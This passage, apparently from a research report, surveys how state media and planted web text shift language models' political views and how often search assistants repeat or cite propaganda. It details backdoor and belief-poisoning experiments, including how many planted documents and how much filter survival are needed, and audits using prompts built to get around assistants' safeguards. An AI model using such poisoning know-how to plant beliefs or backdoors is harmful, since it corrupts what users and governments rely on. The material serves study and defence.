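The researchers then gave each copy the same short post-training, mostly in English. They asked 144 questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether each copy's answer or the original model's was more favourable to China. A score of 50 percent would mean no difference. After training on only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the retrained copy gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time.

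All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect. Both sets of newspaper articles were in Chinese and covered similar subjects, so language and topic cannot explain why the scripted articles had more effect.

Some of the changes were large. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on general web pages both answered that it is, but a copy trained on 64,000 examples of scripted news called China a democracy. The results were less clear when the models were asked whether local elections in China are fair. The original model already called them fair to a certain extent, and the copy trained on general web pages called them fair and wrongly described the system as multi-party. The copy trained on unscripted newspaper articles gave the most critical answer.

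The effect was strongest in Chinese. It carried over to Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, whose writing shares some characters with Chinese. The effect in English was smaller. The team got the same overall result with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B.

The 6,400 figure doesn't show how many articles a propagandist would need, because the researchers gave the model these examples in a block after its original pretraining, and recent text tends to have more influence. In ordinary pretraining, the same articles would be scattered among billions of others. The effect also depends on post-training, and it weakened when the team translated its post-training examples into Chinese. Only controlled poisoning experiments, which mix planted text into pretraining data from the start, can realistically show how much is needed. The 80 percent figure measures how often the answers became more favourable,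 not by how much.

### The same question in Chinese and English

The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so they compared each model's answers in different languages. A model's answers in Chinese should depend more on Chinese-language training text than its answers in English do. If state media has influenced the model, its Chinese answers should be more favorable to China's government than its English ones.

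They put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers so that the nine research assistants judging them could not tell which was which. The research assistants picked the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable 75.3 percent of the time when the subject was China and 52.8 percent of the time, close to chance, when it was another country. When AI models judged the answers, the figures for China were 72.6 percent for answers from GPT-3.5, 84.0 percent for GPT-4o, 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. Within each family, the larger model had the higher figure. Correcting the AI judges' ratings with a sample of human ratings made little difference.

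The gap also appeared with questions from real people, 822 from ChatGPT users and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. In the team's sample of political requests from Chinese-speaking ChatGPT users, half were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay or a text for work, and another 18 percent were for help with proofreading, translation or summaries. Officials may well use assistants for similar tasks, but these users were members of the public.

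Models made in China can be much more pro-China. DeepSeek-R1, for example, gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o to 99 percent of the questions, in both languages. This suggests that a state gains far more influence by controlling how a developer builds a model than by supplying part of the training text.

These tests use English answers as the baseline, so they would not detect a slant that affects both languages equally. A ministry that works in English therefore cannot use the gap between the two languages to judge whether the English answers are free of influence.

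### Beyond China

If control of the media is the cause, models should treat other governments with unfree media in the same way. Waight and colleagues tested this in 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of their national language's speakers, so that one state's media system shapes most of the text in that language. Neither China nor Russia is among them. They asked models about 134 questions per country, in the national language and in English, and compared the results with the press freedom index of Reporters Without Borders, a non-profit.

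In countries with less press freedom, such as Turkmenistan and Vietnam, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. In the countries with the freest media, the answers differed little, or those in the national language were slightly more critical.

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, by which time its models were nearly obsolete. The team therefore reran the test, and Good Authority shows the same pattern for GPT-5.5. According to *Cross-National Audit*, another page on the companion website, a panel of six AI models judged most of the answers this time, and the researchers dropped any question that a model refused in either language. Those exclusions hardly affect the result for GPT-5.5, which refused 2.5 percent of the questions. But DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 percent, so its result leaves out a third of the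 questions, probably including many of the most sensitive.

The relationship across countries is a correlation, and repeating the test on newer models does not change that. Countries with unfree media differ from others in many ways that could affect a model's answers. The researchers ruled out some alternative explanations. The pattern did not appear when they asked about the United States or China in the same 37 languages, so it is not simply a result of models being more polite in some languages than in others. The original pattern held, with one exception, when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the baseline.

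Other explanations are harder to separate. A government that publishes praise usually also censors criticism, and the country comparison does not show which of the two changes a model's answers. Post-training may also make a model more cautious about some governments. *Do language models favor their home countries?*, an audit of four models, discusses how guardrails (limits developers place on a model's answers) can conflict with biases in the data.

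Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, found that models treat some governments differently even when requests are worded the same. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that ten models refused 34 percent of requests for political criticism when the target was in one of five countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14 percent for five freer countries. The board's researchers ran the tests from Australia, where those laws do not apply. In some refusals, the models cited laws against insulting a monarch. Such refusals may come from what a model has learned about foreign law or from a developer's caution, and can occur without propaganda in the training data.

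Waight and colleagues accept that none of their six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six. This explanation is reasonable for China, where they found the text in a training dataset, got commercial models to recite it, and changed a small model by training on it. It has less support for the other 37 countries, where they made only the comparison between languages. Even for China, the experiment that shows cause and effect used small open models, and the companion website's tests of newer commercial models do not include a similar experiment.

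### Ordinary state media is not planted text

The Chinese articles in these studies were not a campaign to influence AI. The scripted ones date from 2012 to 2022, so nearly all appeared before ChatGPT was released. The researchers describe the influence so far as indirect and, they believe, unintentional, and have no evidence that governments were aiming at AI systems. But when a state has the same approved wording published everywhere for its people to read, it also produces the kind of repeated text that models memorise.

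As the researchers warn, the results give governments a reason to try to influence models on purpose. But planted text may not have the same advantages. Waight and colleagues suggest that an institution will influence models most when it publishes a great deal, repeats its key phrases, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mainly in one country. Such influence need not involve propaganda. In a small additional study of vaccination schedules, they found signs that public health bodies influence models in the same way.

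The Pravda network publishes a great deal and repeats itself, but in English it competes with an enormous amount of other text. Unlike the Chinese state at home, it also cannot censor its rivals. Its sites in smaller languages may have a better chance of changing models. DFRLab expects any effect to be clearer outside English, but so far it has published a count only for the English site.

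## How much planted text would it take to change a model's views?

Nobody knows how much planted text it would take to change the views of a large commercial model, because no developer has published a test on one. The most quoted figure, 250 documents, comes from research on backdoors, which work differently from belief shifts. In the belief experiment that used the least planted text, planted text made up one token in every 100,000. That was enough to shift the views of small models before post-training, but in the larger ones most of the shift disappeared after post-training. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that researchers trained or retrained for the purpose, and none comes from public chatbots in everyday use or from inside a government.

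### What 250 documents did

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the number of planted documents matters, rather than their share of the training data. Researchers used to measure the share, which made large models look safe because even a tiny share of their training data is a huge number of documents.

The researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (also called weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the data and trained three models for each combination, for a total of 72.

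Each planted document began with a passage of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write nonsense after the trigger and behave normally without it. The researchers measured nonsense by its perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability that a model gives to token i. A perplexity of 100 means the typical token had a probability of about 1 percent. The team counted a backdoor as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in every size of model, but 100 documents were too few to create a successful backdoor.

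The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035 percent of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest, yet the backdoor worked about equally well in both. The number of planted examples also mattered most when the team taught an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and when they fine-tuned (briefly retrained) finished models to obey harmful requests after a trigger.

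Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

### Why a belief is harder to plant

A trigger phrase can be so rare that no ordinary document contains it, so nothing else in the training data teaches the model a different response. But if planted pages describe a well-known subject, such as a war, one way, the model will also learn from many pages that describe it differently.

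A reader suggested this explanation in a comment on *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, a post about an experiment in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026). The researchers instructed a model to love a target, such as Ronald Reagan or Catholicism, removed mentions of the target from its answers, and fine-tuned other models on them. Those models also became more positive about the target. A mixture of 2,000 planted and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 planted and 6,000 clean. Doubling both gave no larger effect, so the share of planted text seemed to matter for this broad change in sentiment.

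Planting 250 documents does not work for every backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports tests of backdoors meant to trigger an action by an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks. When planted text made up 0.01 percent or 0.0005 percent of the training data, the trigger worked on at most 1.4 percent of prompts after post-training. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, the lower rate would be about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents contained. The researchers ran each setting only once.

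Graf and colleagues nevertheless use the 250 figure in a paper on propaganda, to estimate how many web pages an attacker would need to try. They correctly describe it as a figure for backdoors, but their own training experiments test beliefs, so a reader could easily apply the number to beliefs as well.

In *Puppets or partners?*, Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026) also go beyond their evidence when they suggest that a sustained campaign could give AI systems lasting political biases. They cite Alber and colleagues, who replaced 0.001 percent of medical training tokens with misinformation, and Bowen and colleagues, who put 25 to 100 harmful examples into a fine-tuning set of 5,000. The first result concerns medicine rather than politics. In the second, harmful examples made up 0.5 to 2 percent of a small dataset, a far larger share than a campaign could expect in a pretraining corpus.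 Their suggestion may still be right, but it needs evidence from pretraining on political text.

### The first belief experiment

A year before the 250-document study, Zhang, Rando and colleagues tried to plant beliefs in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The planted text imitated conversations in which a user asks for a comparison and the assistant always favours the same side. Fifty comparisons were between products, such as HP and Epson printers. Another fifty were factual, and the planted answer was always false, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest.

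For each comparison, the team wrote 50 questions, used 40 in the planted text and kept 10 for testing. They then checked whether the model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the planted side than to one favouring its rival. Even after post-training, the models favoured the planted side more often than models without planted text. The 7-billion-parameter model generated a reply to a user stating that Texas is slightly smaller than California.

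In this test, 100 million tokens of planted text made up 0.1 percent of the training data. The paper's lower and better-known figure, 0.001 percent, applies only to a backdoor that makes the model produce nonsense. Zhang and colleagues did not try to plant beliefs at rates below 0.1 percent.

In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 0.1 percent is 15 billion tokens, or 30 million pages of 500 tokens each. The researchers thought an attacker could plant that much because earlier work had estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5 percent of Wikipedia, which made up 4.3 percent of the dataset they used. This argument is weaker for newer datasets. Graf and colleagues count Wikipedia as only 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, the dataset used to train Olmo 3, so by that count even altering all of Wikipedia would not reach 0.1 percent.

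### How much planted text gets in

Before testing what planted comments do to a model, Graf and colleagues put numbers on the three hurdles of placement, capture and filtering.

They found comment sections on 3.4 percent of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. To avoid posting on live websites, they replaced existing comments in archived copies with planted ones. The software that turns a web page into plain text kept 71.9 percent of them. Simple rules like those used for Olmo 3 then passed 28.8 percent of the pages. An English-language filter passed 40.4 percent of the remainder, and a quality filter passed 47.1 percent of what was left. Together the filters let through 5.5 percent:

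P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent

If someone tried to leave a comment on every page in the archive, their text would reach the training data from about one page in 750. At that rate, they would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 planted pages into the data.

The estimate is probably too high for an outsider without accounts on these sites. It counts every page with comments as open to planted text, but fewer than a quarter of those pages accepted posts from unregistered users. Some sites also block automated posting in ways that an archived page doesn't show. In addition, the estimate is based on only one developer's filters.

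Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, which removes backdoors much more often than planted opinions. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase 300 pages with a planted opinion, the opinion survived in 65 percent of them. Backdoors made of random characters after a trigger survived in about 1 percent. A propagandist may need far more text than someone planting a backdoor, but the opinion is more likely to survive rewriting.

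### What it does to small models

The same team's brand experiment used models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. Each poisoned model received planted text about one of three brand pairs: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, or Pfizer and Moderna. The team scored each model by how often it preferred the version of a text that favoured the planted brand. Models without planted text scored between 51 and 57 percent.

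The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to the score, averaged over the three pairs. The percentages in the headings are the planted text's share of pretraining tokens.

| Parameters | Before post-training, 0.001% | Before, 0.01% | Before, 0.1% | After post-training, 0.001% | After, 0.01% | After, 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
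| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

Before post-training, even the lowest rate clearly affected the larger models. At the highest rate, models of all five sizes shifted by about 20 points, so the effect seems to have a ceiling.

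These scores measure which of two sentences a model finds more likely, not what it would write if asked for advice. A model can rate the pro-Boeing sentence higher and still give a balanced comparison. Results for brands also may not apply to political subjects. Few people hold a firm view on whether Citroen offers better roadside assistance than Renault, and training data probably contains little text about it. Far more has been written about wars and disputed borders, and developers may give those subjects special attention in post-training.

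### What post-training removes

At 1.3 billion parameters and the 0.001 percent rate, post-training cut the shift from 11.2 points to 2.3. At the 0.1 percent rate, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15 percent.

Planting a hundred times more text did not visibly increase the effect in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. It ended up 2.3 points above its clean counterpart at the lowest rate and 2.6 points above it at the highest. Differences this small could partly be chance, because each brand pair had only 20 test texts.

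The form of the planted text also mattered. The scores in the table come from text laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which is easy to filter out. Graf and colleagues also tried plain text without those labels, which is closer to ordinary web writing. At the 0.1 percent rate, the plain text moved the 1.3-billion-parameter model by 18.2 points before post-training. After post-training, the model scored 0.3 points below the clean one.

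The post-training used ordinary conversations and safety examples, none of it written to correct the planted opinions. That is encouraging for developers, who do such training anyway. But a drop in the test score doesn't prove that the model has lost the association, and the researchers did not check whether later training or a differently worded question could bring it back.

Zhang and colleagues found more lasting effects in larger models, though also at the 0.1 percent rate and with planted text written as conversations. The two teams used different post-training data and trained their models for different lengths of time, and neither tested which difference matters. Commercial developers do much more post-training than either team, so the effects may fall further in their models than the table shows. In AI agents, post-training can instead strengthen the effect of planted text. In *Agentic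 Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a backdoor planted at the 0.1 percent rate worked on 0.2 percent of prompts before post-training and 20 percent after it, when the model had 32 attempts at each prompt. One likely reason is that a model can hardly carry out an agent's tasks before post-training.

It is also unclear how a model's size affects how easily it can be poisoned. Souly and colleagues cite research in which larger models were easier to poison during fine-tuning, in contrast to the pattern in the table after post-training. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that sensitivity changes during training as well as with size, though its tests used nonsense and language switching rather than beliefs. The largest model in any of these pretraining tests of beliefs had 7 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models have.

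### Count or share?

Since the training data grows with the model in Graf and colleagues' experiment, the amount of planted text at a given rate grows too:

planted tokens ≈ 40 × parameters × planted share

At the 0.001 percent rate, this gives about 26,000 planted tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. This difference could explain why the larger models shifted more. The 65-million-parameter model at the 0.01 percent rate and the 709-million-parameter model at the 0.001 percent rate were trained on similar amounts of planted text, about 260,000 and 284,000 tokens. Before post-training, they shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points, even though planted text was ten times rarer in the larger model's data.

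In these models, the number of planted tokens predicts the shift better than their share does. This resembles the result for backdoors but conflicts with what Draganov and colleagues found in fine-tuning. Another possible explanation is that larger models learn more from each example. The experiment varied model size and data together, so it can't separate the two explanations.

The distinction makes a large difference when applied to the Pravda network. Common Crawl held roughly 40,000 pages from its English site. Suppose that each page has 500 tokens, that all of them pass the filters, and that a developer trains on 15 trillion tokens:

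40,000 × 500 = 20 million planted tokens

20 million ÷ 15 trillion ≈ 0.00013 percent

This share is roughly an eighth of the lowest rate that Graf and colleagues tested, so their results give no direct reason to expect an effect. But the number of planted tokens is 38 times the number that shifted their largest model by 11 points before post-training.

The assumptions could be wrong in either direction. Filters would probably remove most of the pages. The Pravda site is in English, so the language filter can be ignored. If its pages passed the other filters at the same rate as the pages with comments in Graf and colleagues' test, about 14 percent, or 5,400 pages, would survive. On the other hand, the whole network publishes an estimated 3.6 million articles a year. If a developer collected all of them, they would add up to 1.8 billion tokens, or 0.012 percent of the corpus, slightly above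 the middle rate in the experiment. No developer is likely to keep that much after removing duplicates.

The pages also cover many subjects, while every planted passage in the experiment promoted the same brand. If one page in a hundred supported a particular claim about Ukraine, the English site would supply 400 pages on it, totaling 200,000 tokens. Those 400 pages are less than half the number of planted passages the largest model received at the lowest rate.

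### A small share of everything, a large share of one subject

A page about football does little to contradict a planted claim about a port. What the model learns about the port probably depends more on the pages that mention it, so the relevant share may be:

share within a topic = planted pages on the topic ÷ all pages on the topic

In the invented case of Tarvona, suppose that the training data contains 2,000 honest pages that mention the port, and the rival state gets another 500 past the filters. At 500 tokens each, the planted pages would make up less than two millionths of one percent of a 15-trillion-token corpus, but a fifth of its pages about the port. If the corpus also held five million honest pages about the war in Ukraine, adding 40,000 planted ones would make less than 1 percent of the pages on that subject planted.

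This would also help explain why backdoors need so little text. If a trigger appears nowhere else, planted text makes up 100 percent of the text that contains it. An obscure port falls somewhere between such a trigger and a famous war, and the more of a data void a state's text fills, the closer the case is to a backdoor.

Some evidence supports the idea that planted text has more effect where there is little other text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that, across languages, a model tested at six stages of pretraining was more likely to recall facts that appeared more often in the data. A planted alternative may therefore more easily displace a fact that appears rarely. Graf and colleagues also warn that an attacker could more easily saturate a language that has little text on the web. State media account for a large share of the Uyghur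 and Belarusian pages in open datasets, which shows that this can happen without an attack.

Text that contradicts a planted claim may have more influence when it is correct. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes training data in which each problem appeared once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. Models trained on contradictory data tend to prefer the right answer even when both are equally common. That could offer some protection against planted errors in arithmetic, but a claim about a port inspection can't be worked out from general principles, so the model has less basis for rejecting a false one.

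None of the pretraining experiments on beliefs varied the planted text's share of a topic while keeping its total amount fixed, so the importance of that share is still a plausible inference. The danger to small countries and specialised policy questions depends mostly on whether that inference is correct.

### Beliefs implanted in finished models

Training a finished model further on documents that treat a false claim as true can make it believe the claim, and this takes much less computing power. Safety researchers do this to study how models behave with false beliefs. Their experiments show which kinds of text change a model's beliefs, although the training conditions are far more favourable than a propagandist could expect.

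*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than those in the pretraining tests. For each false claim, the researchers had an AI model write 40,000 documents, including news articles and textbook passages, and mixed in the same number of ordinary web pages. The documents averaged 500 tokens, which makes 20 million tokens of planted text for each claim, the same as the estimate for the English Pravda site. But here the planted documents were half of the text in the extra training, which took place after post-training.

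The model usually began to adopt a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. The 6,400 examples of scripted Chinese news that shifted Llama 2's answers are in the same range, though that experiment was about a general slant and the examples came before post-training.

Plausible claims took hold more firmly than absurd ones. A model trained to believe that cakes bake best at 450 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 350 applied the false temperature in related tasks. Such beliefs often survived several turns of argument from a second AI model. Belief in a false law of gravity was more fragile, and the model could identify the error when asked to criticise a text that contained it. The probability that the original model assigned to a false claim explained nearly 60 percent of the variation in results on most of the tests. Claims about recent events, on which the model had no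 earlier information, were among the easiest to implant. News propaganda often consists of such claims.

Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none at all, and the model adopted the claims about equally in each case. A propaganda site with no reputation might therefore change a model's views as much as a respected newspaper could, provided its text gets through the filters.

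Paraphrases of a single description taught the model to give the false answer to a direct question about as well as many different kinds of document did, but varied documents worked much better when the model had to use the claim in an indirect task. A network that copies the same story across its sites might therefore teach a model to repeat a claim without making it reason from the claim. In a government briefing, reasoning from a false claim could be worse than repeating it, because the claim may never appear in the text that an official reads.

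A model also treats an implanted belief differently from a claim it has just been shown. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) studied a model with 8 billion parameters. When the model went along with a false claim in its instructions, it almost always said where the claim came from. Models trained on 10,000 documents about a claim used it as their own knowledge and held to it more firmly when a user pushed back.

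These studies implant one fact at a time. Slocum and colleagues note that they did not test larger systems of belief or values, which are closer to what a state wants to implant when it tries to win sympathy for its foreign policy.

### When clean text strengthens the poison

Adding clean text to poisoned data can strengthen the poison rather than weaken it. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of this. The researchers instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German 72 percent of the time if the question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

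In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears together with the number task, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German, and it tends to connect German with the task. The clean lists show the same task without Michael and without German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. The researchers express this in a simple statistical model:

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n_c))

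L is the fraction of the trait that the model shows when the trigger is present. nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task (a) and to the trigger (c). With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of about 3 percent. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76 percent, while adding unrelated clean text (q = 0) leaves it at 3 percent.

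The effect extends beyond number lists. Old-fashioned bird names made a model write like someone from the nineteenth century in 8.1 percent of its answers to a user named Michael. Adding modern-sounding bird names for other users raised that to 71.9 percent.

The trigger is the important condition for propaganda. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from the number lists, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. A belief shift has no trigger, so this result gives no reason to think honest reporting would strengthen one. In other research they review, making a quarter of the training data clean nearly eliminated a planted trait.

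A place name could conceivably blur the distinction. If a state's articles always praised its own port, and ordinary shipping news described other ports neutrally, the contrast might teach a model to be favourable only when that port comes up. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned small models on carefully matched examples and did not test pretraining, where web text would rarely contain such a clear contrast.

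## How often do AI assistants repeat or cite such text when they search the web?

Estimates range from 5 to about 70 percent of answers, mainly because researchers asked different kinds of questions and counted different things. When a false claim appears only on propaganda sites, AI assistants often repeat it, though in many answers they also name its source or note that nobody has confirmed it. On better-covered subjects, they get most facts right but still cite Russian state media, especially when they answer in Russian. In the more recent tests, they rarely cite the Pravda network.

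These findings come from audits, in which researchers ask assistants a fixed set of questions and score the answers. They tested public assistants or the commercial models behind them. Nobody has published an audit of an assistant that a government uses internally.

### Two audits of the Pravda network's claims

The best-known figure, 33 percent, comes from NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard chose 15 false claims that the network had spread and put each one to ten assistants in three styles, which gave 450 answers. The innocent style was a neutral question about the claim, and the leading style was a question that assumed the claim was true. The malign style was a prompt meant to make the assistant produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards.

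NewsGuard counted an answer as a failure if it repeated the false claim, even with a caveat urging caution. Of the answers, 33.6 percent failed, 48.2 percent debunked the claim, and 18.2 percent were non-responses, in which the assistant said, for example, that it lacked the context to judge. Fifty-six answers, or 12 percent, linked to Pravda articles that carried false claims.

NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) gives a lower figure for the network's claims, 24 percent. It is not comparable with the 33 percent, because this time NewsGuard also counted non-responses as failures. On the same basis the March figure would be:

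33.6 + 18.2 = 51.8 percent

The failure rate therefore fell by more than half in two months, though the two headline figures don't show this. The assistants may have improved, or the claims in the May test may have been easier.

Between those two audits, on 22 April 2025, academics in Britain and Switzerland ran a test and got a far lower result. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 prompts in English to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They ran each prompt four times from each of two cities, which produced 416 answers. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, three concerned claims that reputable media had widely debunked, and five concerned stories so specific that only Pravda sites carried them, such as those about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia.

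Only 21 answers, or 5 percent, confirmed a false claim. Thirty-four, or 8 percent, cited a Pravda site, but just four used it to support the claim. Most of the rest warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation. But about a third of them treated the Pravda article as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one answer called the site itself a source of disinformation. DFRLab had noticed the same omission a month earlier, when ChatGPT and Gemini used Pravda content without mentioning the network's links to Russia, even though they also cited reports that exposed them.

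Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure questions designed to evade safety filters, and for treating claims that an assistant flagged as disinformation as if it had repeated them. The last criticism goes too far, because under NewsGuard's scoring rules an answer that identifies the claim as misinformation counts as a debunk. An answer that repeats the claim and only urges caution does count as a failure, but that probably explains little of the gap. In NewsGuard's first audit, in 2024, which Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda* covers, 152 answers repeated a false claim outright and 29 did so with a disclaimer. If the proportions were similar in March 2025, about 28 percent of the answers repeated a claim with no caveat.

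The choice of questions probably matters more. NewsGuard designed a third of its prompts to produce misinformation, and it published only a combined result for the three prompt styles. But assistants also answered some plain questions wrongly. When NewsGuard asked whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, four of the ten assistants repeated the claim as fact, though it came from a video that Russian propagandists had staged.

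The 5 percent figure is also fragile because it rests on only 13 prompts, each with 32 answers. One more prompt that drew only false answers would have more than doubled it. Gemini gave two thirds of the false answers, but Copilot gave almost all the Pravda citations, so a count of citations would have singled out a different assistant.

### Counting sources instead of false claims

An assistant can cite propaganda without saying anything false. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a non-profit that studies extremism and disinformation, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek on five subjects connected with the war in Ukraine. Each subject had a neutral question, a biased question and a "malicious" one that demanded evidence for a fixed opinion. On military recruitment, the neutral question was whether Ukraine was having trouble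 finding soldiers, the biased one asked when Ukraine would surrender, and the malicious one asked for examples of Ukraine forcibly taking men off the street. Asking each assistant every question in five languages produced 300 answers.

Eighteen percent of the answers cited at least one source that the institute attributes to the Russian state. These sources include official websites, broadcasters such as RT and sites with hidden state links. The share was 11 percent for neutral questions, 18 percent for biased ones and 24 percent for malicious ones. Almost a quarter of the answers on recruitment cited such a source, while answers on Ukrainian refugees did so least often. Only two links in the audit led to the Pravda network. Maristany de las Casas did not score whether the answers were true.

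By far the largest audit comes from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, a NATO-accredited body outside the alliance's command structure. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from four AI search assistants: Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search and Google's AI Overviews. It found that 34.6 percent of the Russian-language answers cited a source that a hostile state owns or influences, compared with 9.8 percent of the English answers and 4.0 percent of the Latvian ones.

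The Russian figure does not mean that a third of what these assistants cited was propaganda. One hostile link is enough for an answer to count, so answers with many links are more likely to qualify:

P(at least one hostile citation) = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

Here s is the chance that any one citation is hostile, and n is the number of citations in the answer. As an invented example, if every answer has ten citations and each citation has an independent 4 percent chance of being hostile, about a third of answers will contain at least one hostile citation.

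Most of the hostile citations went to openly Russian state media and institutions, and just 1 percent went to the Pravda network. The answers were generally factual, but the assistants rarely told readers that a source belonged to a state. The experiment on territorial disputes by Li and colleagues left open how often live searches return state media. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues show that live searches do return it, at least in Russian. That finding does not show whether state media tilted the answers about the Latvian election.

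### Claims that only propaganda sites cover

Other auditors based their questions on existing propaganda. In *GEO for Geopolitics*, written for the British think tank Demos, Miller, Perry and Devine took 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a false human rights organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group. The EU and the United States have both imposed sanctions on the foundation. One claim is that Ukraine is short of electricity because of Zelensky's cryptocurrency mining. The researchers asked five models about the claims in English, French and German and collected 3,000 answers.

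*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 52 percent of the answers rejected or debunked the claim in some way. In 16.6 percent, the model either endorsed the claim or presented the foundation's reporting as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9 percent discussed the subject without mentioning the sanctions. Leaving out the sanctions is a different and milder fault, so adding these answers to the 16.6 percent would exaggerate how often the models spread the claims.

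OpenAI objected that the researchers had used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model since retired, through its developer service and not through ChatGPT. Mistral made a similar point about the difference between its raw models and its finished product. These objections are somewhat persuasive about what the public sees, but less so about what an organisation gets from its own tool built on a developer service.

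The highest figures come from the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. The Index chose questions about data voids, which are topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly mention. Each model gave 128 answers about false or contested claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70 percent of its answers and Mistral in 71 percent.

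"Repeated" has a broad meaning here, because it includes answers that went on to question the claim. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28 percent and Mistral in 48 percent. As shares of all the answers, these are:

Claude: 0.70 × 0.28 ≈ 20 percent

Mistral: 0.71 × 0.48 ≈ 34 percent

One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. It had not, but Russian state media reported that it had. Mistral answered yes and named the Russian defence ministry as its source, with no caveat. Claude also repeated the ministry's statement, but added that it had found reports only in Russian state media and no independent confirmation.

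Mistral was also inconsistent. The Index asked it about Volnoye eight times, and its answers ranged from saying there was no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact. An official who asked once could have received any of these answers. If the Index asked every question eight times, the 128 answers cover only 16 questions, a small number for comparing two models.

Claude read pages from TASS, RT or Sputnik during its searches and the Index never recorded Mistral doing so, yet Mistral was less accurate, presenting more claims as true. Only one of Claude's two search methods produced citations, so the Index relied on the text of the answers to identify Claude's sources. Audits that count links will miss sources that a model uses without citing.

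### Why the figures differ so much

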